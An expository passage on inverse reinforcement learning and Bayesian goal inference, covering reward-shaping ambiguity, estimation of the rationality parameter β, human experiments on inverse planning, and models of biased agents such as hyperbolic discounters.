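|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Home to near café | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
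| Near café to home | 0 | −4 | 0.25 | −3.75 |
| Near café to far café | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Far café to near café | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Far café, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two sets of rewards seem to describe people who want different things. Under the shaped rewards, the woman gets 3 for leaving the far café and only 1 for staying, but if she leaves, she loses 4 at her next step. On each square, the difference in value between her two moves is the same under both sets, so she behaves the same way.

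### A theorem proved twice

For a Boltzmann agent whose β, transition probabilities and discount factor are all known, potential shaping is the only ambiguity that remains. Kang credits the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who gave the version for IRL in 2021. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy if and only if, for some potential Φ,

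r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula makes the logarithm of an action's probability equal to Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The observer knows π but not V. Any choice of V gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, and changing V amounts to shaping. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the same formula to write down every reward function that fits, including those that change over time. In the street example, there are six unknown rewards, one for each move, but only three observed proportions, one for each square, so three numbers remain free.

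A perfectly optimal agent reveals even less. Suppose the observer knows that the woman's reward depends only on which square she is on. If she is optimal, the observer learns only the two inequalities given earlier. If she is a Boltzmann agent, the observer can recover her reward function up to a constant, because shaping would make the reward depend on her move as well as her square unless every square had the same potential. Her mistakes are informative because she makes those that lose more reward less often.

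### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) suggests comparing the ambiguity that a data source leaves with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. Either column of rewards in the shaping table is adequate for getting a robot to do well on the same street, but the all-zero reward is not, because it would give the robot no information about where to go.

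Some changes to the street are harmless too. Suppose the city charges a toll for entering the far café, and the observer knows how much the toll reduces the woman's reward. The original and shaped rewards for that move both fall by that amount, so the two functions still differ only by shaping and predict the same behaviour. Changing a car tax, as in Rawat and Rust's Danish example, is closer to adding a toll than to changing where roads lead.

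Now suppose a new alley opens, so that a step back from the far café takes the woman straight home. By her original rewards, she should still stay at the far café, which is worth 2. An assistant that planned her mornings with the shaped rewards would still give her a reward of 3 for stepping back. It would send her in a loop from the far café to home, on to the near café and back to the far café. It would compute a value of about 3.4 for this plan, which is worth only 1.1 by her original rewards.

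The assistant goes wrong because it assigns all 3 points to the act of stepping back. Two of those points were the discounted potential of the near café, where the step used to end. If the assistant had known this, it would have dropped those two points when the alley opened and told her to stay. But nothing she did on the old street could have shown which part of the 3 depended on where she ended up.

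### Ways to remove the ambiguity

Econometricians usually fix the reward of one reference action in every state. In Kang's example, Rust's model of bus engines, the reference action is replacing the engine. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough to recover all the other rewards. The ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their values. If the reference action has a reward of 0, its probability also gives an equation for V:

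V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, reference action] − log π(reference action | s)

This equation has exactly one solution, and the rewards of the other actions follow from it.

In the street example, suppose the observer assumes that stepping back has a reward of 0 on every square. Only one shaped version of the woman's reward function fits this assumption. It assigns 0.5 to stepping from the near café to the far one, 0.5 to staying at the far café and 0 to everything else. Kang calls the assumption a normalization rather than a restriction because it rules out no pattern of behaviour. That is true, but the assumption can still be false about the woman. In the original rewards, she gets 1 for any step that begins at the far café, even one that takes her away, so the observer recovers the wrong rewards even though they fit every walk she takes.

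Watching the same agent in another environment gives the observer evidence in place of the assumption that a reference action requires. If the woman stays at the far café after the alley opens, the observer can reject the shaped rewards. Watching her for more mornings on the unchanged street would not help distinguish them from the original rewards, but a change in her patience could. With a discount factor of 0.1, the shaped rewards would make her leave the far café for an immediate 3, since the penalty of 4 a step later would hardly count, while the original rewards would still make her stay. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues both found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

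Machine-learning researchers have also tried to separate reward from shaping automatically. In *adversarial IRL*, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner is trained to make its moves indistinguishable from the expert's. The classifier's score consists of a reward term and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate correctly. Kang shows that, even if training succeeds completely, the score contains only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly. The score can be split correctly only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic effects, the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

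Shehab and colleagues instead prefer simple reward functions among those that fit. They give an efficient algorithm for finding the function that changes least often over time, and a method for finding one that uses few features. Preferring simple functions is sensible when the observer has reason to think the agent's wants are simple. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the penalty λ.

### How much data the observer needs

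Real observers have limited data, and until recently the known guarantees for IRL were weak. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the paths the fitted model predicts and the paths the agent takes. The part of this gap beyond what the best available weights would leave shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed paths. Halving the bound on it therefore takes twice as many paths, whereas it took four times as many under earlier bounds, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

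The squared error in the weights also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the error itself shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure errors in the weights by how strongly they affect the fit, so an error that makes no difference to behaviour counts as zero, however large it is. Faster convergence therefore brings the observer sooner to the set of reward functions that fit, but does not help distinguish between those that differ only by shaping.

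### Agents who respond to other agents

The problem is harder when the agent's best action depends on what someone else does. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it according to the Boltzmann formula. One of their examples is a team of rangers trying to anticipate poachers.

Suppose rangers split their time equally between the north and south of a park. One poacher gains 4 by hunting where there are no rangers and loses 4 by hunting where there are. Another is indifferent to everything. Both expect an average payoff of 0 in either place, so both hunt in the north half the time, and we can't distinguish them however often we observe them. If the rangers now guard only the north, the first poacher (with β = 1) will go south more than 99.9% of the time, while the second will still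 go north half the time.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method that uses responses to only one leader policy can guarantee a better than even chance of bringing the leader's loss below a certain fixed amount, even with infinite data. They instead have the leader experiment with policies chosen to reveal the most about the follower's reward. After K rounds, the leader's loss is at most roughly proportional to 1/√K, and in the worst case no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

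The method assumes that the follower responds to each policy as if it were the only one. It therefore does not account for a poacher who realizes that the rangers are experimenting and hunts in the wrong place for a while to mislead them.

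## Inferring an agent's goal and its efficiency together

The methods in the previous section assume that the agent is perfect or fix its β in advance. An observer who does not know how reliably the agent chooses can infer β along with the goal from the same actions.

Inverse planning does this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief, β) × P(goal, belief, β)

The first factor on the right comes from a model of planning, in which the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each step the agent took, given a goal, a belief about the surroundings and a value of β. The second factor is the observer's prior probability for that combination. To find the probability of one goal, the observer adds up the results for that goal over every belief and every β.

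### One wrong step in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has a goal at each end, the agent knows where both are, and each step costs it 1. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, because the agent must also undo it. The values of the two possible steps therefore differ by 2, and the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(step towards the goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

The probability that the agent steps toward its goal is 73.1% if it is careless, with β = 0.5, and 98.2% if it is careful, with β = 2. An observer starts out thinking that both goals are equally likely and that both values of β are equally likely. The observer then sees the agent take four steps right and one step left, without reaching either end.

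| Goal | β | Probability of these five steps | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.731⁴ × 0.269 = 0.0768 | 78.9% |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.269⁴ × 0.731 = 0.0038 | 3.9% |
| Right | 2 | 0.982⁴ × 0.018 = 0.0167 | 17.2% |
| Left | 2 | 0.018⁴ × 0.982 = 0.0000001 | 0.0001% |

The right-hand goal would have a probability of 95.3% if the observer knew that β was 0.5, or 99.9994% if they knew it was 2. With β unknown, the probability is 96.1%.

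Adding the table's two rows for each value of β gives 0.0806 for β = 0.5 and 0.0167 for β = 2, so the observer now considers the lower value about 4.8 times as probable. After the four right steps alone, the higher value would have been 3.2 times as probable. The single left step reverses this because a careless agent (β = 0.5) is 15 times as likely as a careful one (β = 2) to take a wrong step, while the careful agent is only 1.3 times as likely to take a correct one.

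### Weak desires pursued carefully

The observer could estimate β in the corridor only because it knew the cost of a step. If each step cost c, the probability of a correct step would be 1 / (1 + exp(−2βc)). An agent with β = 2 and a step cost of 1 would behave exactly like an agent with β = 0.5 and a step cost of 4.

Inferring desires poses the same problem. Suppose one woman values coffee 1 unit more than tea and has a β of 2, while another values it 4 units more and has a β of 0.5. Both choose coffee 88% of the time. An observer can infer only the product of β and reward from their choices, and so can't distinguish a weak desire pursued carefully from a strong one pursued carelessly.

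*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity for players in competitive games, using a temperature τ = 1/β. Multiplying the rewards and τ by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so an observer who assumes the wrong τ recovers rewards on the wrong scale.

The scale often makes no difference when the observer predicts one person's choices in familiar conditions, but it matters when the observer compares people or expects β to change. An assistant with one coffee left cannot tell from the two women's choices which of them wants it more. If both took more time to decide, so that β was 2 for each, the first would still choose coffee 88% of the time, while the second would almost always choose it.

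To set the scale, the observer needs information that the choices do not contain. One option is to assign each step a utility of −1, which lets the observer measure everything else in steps. But this assumes that everyone dislikes walking equally, so the observer will mistake a strong dislike of walking for careful decision-making.

Another way to estimate β is to use a task in which the observer knows the person's goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers methods that infer a reward function from people's judgements and use it to train an AI system. It notes that β cannot be identified without such a calibration task, and that the usual model sets β to 1.

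Observing an agent in several tasks helps if something about the agent stays the same across them. Suppose a woman is as careful in choosing drinks as in a quiz that pays €1 for each correct answer, and the observer assumes that €1 is worth 1 unit to her. The observer can then infer her β from her quiz answers, and use it to infer from her choices of drink what coffee is worth to her in euros. If the observer didn't know the stakes in either task, multiplying all her rewards by 4 and dividing β by 4 would fit her choices in both tasks just as well.

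The observer can also rely on a prior based on other people. Suppose 80% of people have a β of 2 and the rest have a β of 0.5, and that gaps of 1 and 4 units between coffee and tea are equally common in both groups. Someone who chooses coffee 88% of the time then has an 80% chance of being a careful person with a weak preference. Seeing more of her choices won't change that figure, because both explanations predict them equally well.

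### Do people infer goals this way?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared Bayesian models with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze with three possible goals. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

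In the second experiment, another 16 people saw 95 animations and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point on its path. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths, then judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

All the models used the Boltzmann formula with a penalty for each step proportional to its distance, but they differed in their assumptions about goals. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, cross-validated to avoid favouring models with more adjustable parameters.

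| The model's assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The alien may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a simple rule that does not require observers to consider the whole path. It did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly towards one goal. Trials were more informative when the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well but the alien had earlier gone around a wall instead of through its gap. Going through the gap would have been the shorter way to B, so viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the simple rule rated the two about equally.

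These experiments also show that estimates of β depend on which goals the observer considers. In the first experiment, the value that best matched people's judgements was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal, 2.0 for the model with changing goals and 2.5 for the model with subgoals. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise in the alien's actions, so it fit best with a lower β, which makes those actions more random.

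The corridor shows the same effect. Suppose the left step came last, β is known to be 2, and after each step there is a 10% chance that the agent switches goals. The observer should think it 86% likely that the agent is heading left. An observer who rules out a switch would still be almost certain that the agent is heading right.

Baker and colleagues fitted β to the viewers' judgements, so β describes how reliable the viewers seemed to think the alien was. The best-fitting values were lower in the second experiment, where the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The results are good evidence that the models roughly describe how people reason in simple mazes. But like Heider and Simmel's film, the experiments cannot test whether people's inferences are accurate.

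### Adding false beliefs

In the maze experiments, the alien knew where everything was. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that could not see everything. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot and walks past it to check the far spot, which is hidden behind a building. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

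People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not in the scene. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would explain the walk. If he had wanted Mexican food but known that the truck was absent, he would have had no reason to look. If he had expected the Mexican truck but preferred Korean food, he would have stopped at the first truck.

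The full model computes what the student can see from each position, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and assumes he weighs the food against a small penalty for each step. It then infers his desires and initial beliefs together. The researchers compared it with versions that lacked one component and with a rule based on the direction of movement. In the first experiment, 16 people rated desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, people saw only the agent's path and inferred where three food carts were.

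| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Steps cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model made it worse at predicting people's judgements about both desires and beliefs, which supports the view that people infer the two together. The movement rule matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it had ten weights fitted to the first experiment and needed 48 new ones for the second. The full model used the same principles in both experiments.

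The correlation of 0.91 for desires mainly reflects differences between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to the small differences in people's desire ratings. The researchers also excluded five other scenarios because no rational agent would have acted that way, so the results do not show how well the model matches people's judgements of irrational behaviour.

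### A baseline for each agent

People walk differently when they are late, tired or cheerful, and some always sway or take a roundabout route. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020) proposed that observers judge an agent's efficiency against how that agent usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when working out its goal. In the second, people described what they saw in their own words. Whether they explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how efficient it was for that agent, not on the path's objective efficiency.

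A single β can represent an agent that often strays from the shortest path, but it models the straying as random. An agent that hops sideways at every third step is inefficient, but in a predictable way. An observer who has learned the pattern can ignore the hops and still infer the goal confidently from the other steps, whereas lowering β would weaken the evidence from every step.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns a separate β and separate preferences for each agent. The model is designed for the benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues, in which an observer sees eight familiarization trials and then judges whether a ninth is surprising.

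The model is *hierarchical* because it has one level for the agent and another for each trial. Each agent n has an efficiency βₙ and a list of probabilities θₙ for choosing each object as its goal. The observer starts with the same priors over βₙ and θₙ for every agent. In each trial, the agent uses θₙ to pick a goal from the objects it can reach. It then moves according to the Boltzmann formula with its βₙ, with a penalty of 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one.

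In the corridor example, the observer expected a step towards the goal 86% of the time before the agent moved. After the five steps, the observer gives β = 0.5 a probability of 83%, and so expects this agent to step towards its next goal only 77% of the time. A second walk like the first would raise the probability of β = 0.5 to 96%. When a different agent appears, the observer again expects a step towards the goal 86% of the time.

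Preferences work similarly. If the prior counts as one earlier choice of a red object and one of a blue object, an agent that then chooses the blue object in all eight familiarization trials has a 90% chance of choosing it again. A new agent has a 50% chance of choosing the blue object.

This structure partly avoids the confound between β and reward. In the model, how much the agent wants the object doesn't affect how directly it walks there, so βₙ depends only on movements whose costs are assumed. But the confound remains in θₙ, because a 90% chance of choosing blue could reflect either a mild preference and careful choices or a strong preference and careless ones.

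The model's measure of surprise depends on how much the ninth trial changes its estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency, and on how improbable the agent's movements were given everything observed before. A detour therefore counts as surprising after eight direct walks but not after eight erratic ones. The model scored above 94% on every task in the benchmark. A later section compares these scores with those of neural networks.

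### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

In all the models so far, the agent knows the value of every action and sometimes fails to take the best one. People more often go wrong because they have not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that search for a plan until they reach a limit on how many situations they will consider. The agents follow the most promising partial plan they have found and search again when it runs out. The limit varies at random from one search to the next, and very short and very long searches are both rare.

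The difference matters because planning mistakes produce runs of wrong steps. In the corridor, an agent that has made a bad plan will deliberately take three wrong steps in a row. A Boltzmann agent with β = 2 would take all three only about 6 times in a million, because its errors are independent.

One test maze had three gems behind locked doors, and each key opened one door. In one example, the agent used its only key on a door that brought it closer to the blue gem, without realizing that it needed two more keys from elsewhere in the maze. It could no longer get the gem. An observer who assumed that the agent planned well would conclude that it never wanted the blue gem, but the model inferred that it did.

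The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and the partial plan that the agent may be following. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the agent's next position and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, which saves much calculation. In the gem maze, this method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard Boltzmann model that had to work out the best action in every situation beforehand.

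In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten of these mazes, six of which involved backtracking, detours or failure. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. When an agent turned back to fetch a key, people's judgements of its goal changed, and so did the planning model's. The Boltzmann model's tended not to, because it treated turning back as a likely random error. The study was small. The Boltzmann model also used a preset noise level, and fitting β instead might have narrowed the gap.

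Most of the accuracy tests favoured the planning model because they used paths generated by optimal agents or by the model itself. But it also did well on paths produced by five people. Three quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building task, which had five.

### What a wrong β costs

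Many systems that learn from people still use one preset value of β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reward a learner loses when that value is wrong. Simulated people gave feedback about routes through a grid of coloured squares, where the colours determined the reward. A learner inferred the reward function from this feedback and used it to plan a route. The loss was the difference in true reward between the learner's route and the best possible one.

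One learner assumed that β was 1, while another first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about four known reward functions. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the second learner did much better than the first and performed almost as well as a learner that knew the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

For example, suppose the agent in the corridor wants the right-hand goal but has a β of 0.5, so its first step is wrong 27% of the time. After a wrong first step, an observer who correctly assumes a β of 0.5 will be 73% confident in the wrong goal, while one who assumes 2 will be 98% confident. Both observers would guess the same goal, but the second will take far greater risks based on that guess.

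Underestimating β mostly means that the observer takes longer to become confident in the right goal. If the agent's β is really 2 and the observer assumes 0.5, the observer is only 73% confident after one correct step, but 99.3% confident after five.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that, if a person always chooses perfectly, no reward function fits the choices better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which differs between reward functions. In general, a reward function with a larger gap between the best option and the others can fit perfect choices better than the true one. The simulations and the argument about overconfidence therefore support the advice to err towards a low β better than this proof does.

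The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task and so chooses among many possible paths, while in a *comparison* they choose between two. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when β was high and comparisons were more informative when it was low, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A careless person can produce an uninformative demonstration in many ways, but for a comparison the learner can select two paths that make even an unreliable answer useful.

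In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. To calibrate β this way, researchers must give people a goal to pursue, and people may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals.

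Some researchers let β vary from one question to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for judgements that are likely to be unreliable, so that those judgements have less influence on the inferred reward function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. With two options, this leaves a 5% chance of a wrong answer even when one option is vastly better, while the Boltzmann formula alone would make such an answer almost impossible.

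All these adjustments treat mistakes as noise. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome, estimating β gave no improvement over setting it to 1.

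## Inferring preferences from systematic mistakes

Estimating β did not help with overoptimistic people because no value of β describes someone who errs in the same direction every time. An observer can correct for random errors. Suppose a woman with β = 1 values lunch at a vegetarian café 1 unit more than a doughnut. She will still choose the doughnut 27% of the time, and an observer who sees enough lunches can infer the 1-unit difference from that rate. Now suppose she gives in to temptation and chooses the doughnut on 80% of days because her route passes the shop. The same observer will conclude that she values the doughnut 1.4 units more than the café, and seeing more lunches will make the observer more certain of this.

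*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues modelled *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With an ordinary discount factor γ, the ratio between the values of two rewards stays the same as both come closer, so an agent that prefers one keeps preferring it. With hyperbolic discounting the ratio changes, so an agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

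In their main example, an agent can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two identical branches of a doughnut shop. Suppose the café is worth 10, a doughnut is worth 6 and k is 1.

| Lunch | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut, first branch | 7 | 0.75 | |
| Doughnut, second branch | 8 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Café, by the short route past the second branch | 10 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
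| Café, by the long route | 12 | 0.77 | |

Alice is a *naive* discounter, who assumes she will keep weighing her options as she does now. She takes the short route to the café, but one step from the second branch, she values the doughnut more than the café, so she gets the doughnut instead. Beth is a *sophisticated* discounter with the same tastes. She foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut worth only 0.67 to her now, so she takes the long route and reaches the café.

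No consistent agent that planned well would do what Alice did, because such an agent would go to the nearer branch if it wanted a doughnut and walk on if it wanted the café.

These agents follow the Boltzmann formula, apart from the discounting. The observer uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the agent's utilities, beliefs, β and k, and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or not a hyperbolic discounter. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework for this kind of joint inference.

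The model of Evans and colleagues infers from Alice's walk that she is either naive or very noisy in her choices. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she would not have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the shop. With the distances above and no noise, the café must be worth between 8.25 and 12.

If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, Beth may also have gone that way because she wanted noodles and did not know about the closure, then settled for the café. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but we cannot infer from it how much she likes them if she knew the shop was closed.

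The model can infer a preference for the option that the agent chose less often. In one test, the data were three walks by the same agent. Two ended with doughnuts, and one took the long route to the café. The model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the walk to the café as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew which places were open, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

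In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's without that information. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation below both. Temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as the figures of 8.25 and 12 illustrate.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. With so few people, that figure is not reliably different from an even split, but if they had only counted meals, they would all have said doughnuts. Like the maze experiments, these studies do not test whether people's inferences are correct.

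The model also assumes that Alice's real preferences are her undiscounted utilities rather than her wishes at the shop door. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) makes a similar assumption in a different model. An impulsive system 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a deliberate system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 decides, but when it overrules system 1, it loses ψ for each unit of value that system 1 gives up.

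If ψ is 3, the agent eats the doughnut, because −1 is better than 1 − 3 = −2. An observer who assumes a single rational agent will conclude that the agent likes doughnuts and may supply more, intending to help. Removing the doughnuts would be better for system 2, which would then get the smoothie, worth 1, with no impulse to overrule. Peysakhovich shows that standard IRL can recommend interventions that harm such an agent, judged by system 2's goals. The agent's choices alone are not enough to establish that the observer should serve those goals.

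### Good predictions from wrong preferences

Steinhardt and Evans argue that testing a model's predictions is an unreliable way to find out whether the model is wrong, because an algorithm can compare its predictions only with the agent's actions, not with the agent's preferences.

They imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work correctly predicts their behavior on 99 of the days. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if small errors elsewhere make it wrong on two days, it scores worse than the first model, which is wrong about what the person wants.

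A more detailed record might favour the true explanation, because people who work towards a goal work differently from people who enjoy the task. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but cite language modelling as a warning. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated a sentence as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees. The comparison shows that a better explanation can predict less accurately than a cruder one, but not how often this happens with human behaviour.

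The available data make the problem worse. Internet companies hold short records of many people, and even the long records mostly cover what people do online. A record may show a student reading course notes every night but omit the exam and the internship that followed.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious task. Doing the work lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the observer wants to infer the reward for finishing. A perfectly rational agent would either start on the first day or never start, because delay slightly reduces the reward. A hyperbolic discounter may keep waiting. If k is 1, work put off until tomorrow seems half as unpleasant today as work done now.

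The simulated agent waits until the last day and then does the task. After six days, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that the agent thinks finishing isn't worth the effort. When the agent finishes, that observer attributes all nine days of delay to noise and returns almost to its original estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the agent doesn't care about finishing. An assistant relying on the first observer's inference could have cancelled the task on day six.

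### Biases that reveal more than optimal behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases by altering one equation. The *Bellman equation* defines the value of a state to an optimal agent:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that the action could lead to. Each part of the equation can introduce a different kind of mistake.

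| Part altered | Bias | How the agent departs from optimal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes takes worse actions |
| Transition probabilities P | Illusion of control | Exaggerates or understates how predictable outcomes are |
| Transition probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Compresses large rewards and weighs losses differently from gains |
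| Adding up rewards | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia or hyperbolic discounting | Gives too little weight to later rewards |

The researchers simulated agents with each bias at various strengths in 20 small random environments. An observer who knew the bias and its exact strength tried to infer which of 64 reward functions an agent had. At many strengths, especially the extremes, this was harder than with an optimal agent. But with 30 observed steps, every bias except prospect bias made it easier at one or more strengths. Optimism helped most, followed by illusion of control and Boltzmann noise. Results were similar in a small grid.

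A bias helps us infer rewards when it makes agents with different rewards behave differently. Boltzmann noise does this because, as in the street example, an agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an observer can learn nothing about an agent's reward function from an optimal policy, but can identify it exactly from a Boltzmann policy.

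Short-sightedness made drivers' preferences easier to infer in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them reduced the observer's uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

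These benefits disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann agents with β = 10, its inferences were often worse than its prior. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted agent takes a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer wrongly infers that the larger reward is not worth much more.

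Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than that assumption.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. They did not test this on people. Their evidence that biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than optimal behaviour comes from simulated agents, with each bias set to its most informative level. The results are better evidence that ignoring a bias harms inference than that real people's biases will help it.

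### Which errors IRL tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which differences between the observer's model and the agent's actual behaviour are harmless. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
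|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The agent may follow any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |

A wrong β is harmless here because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. A wrong β did cause losses in the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, because their learner had limited data.

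An observer who needs only the optimal policies can use the Boltzmann model even if the agent deviates from it considerably. For instance, the agent could be careful in some states and careless in others. But the inferred policies are guaranteed to be optimal only if the agent takes the best action most often, which someone who gives in to the doughnut on most days does not do.

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not necessarily give nearly correct preferences, although Skalse and Abate had thought in 2022 that it presumably would.

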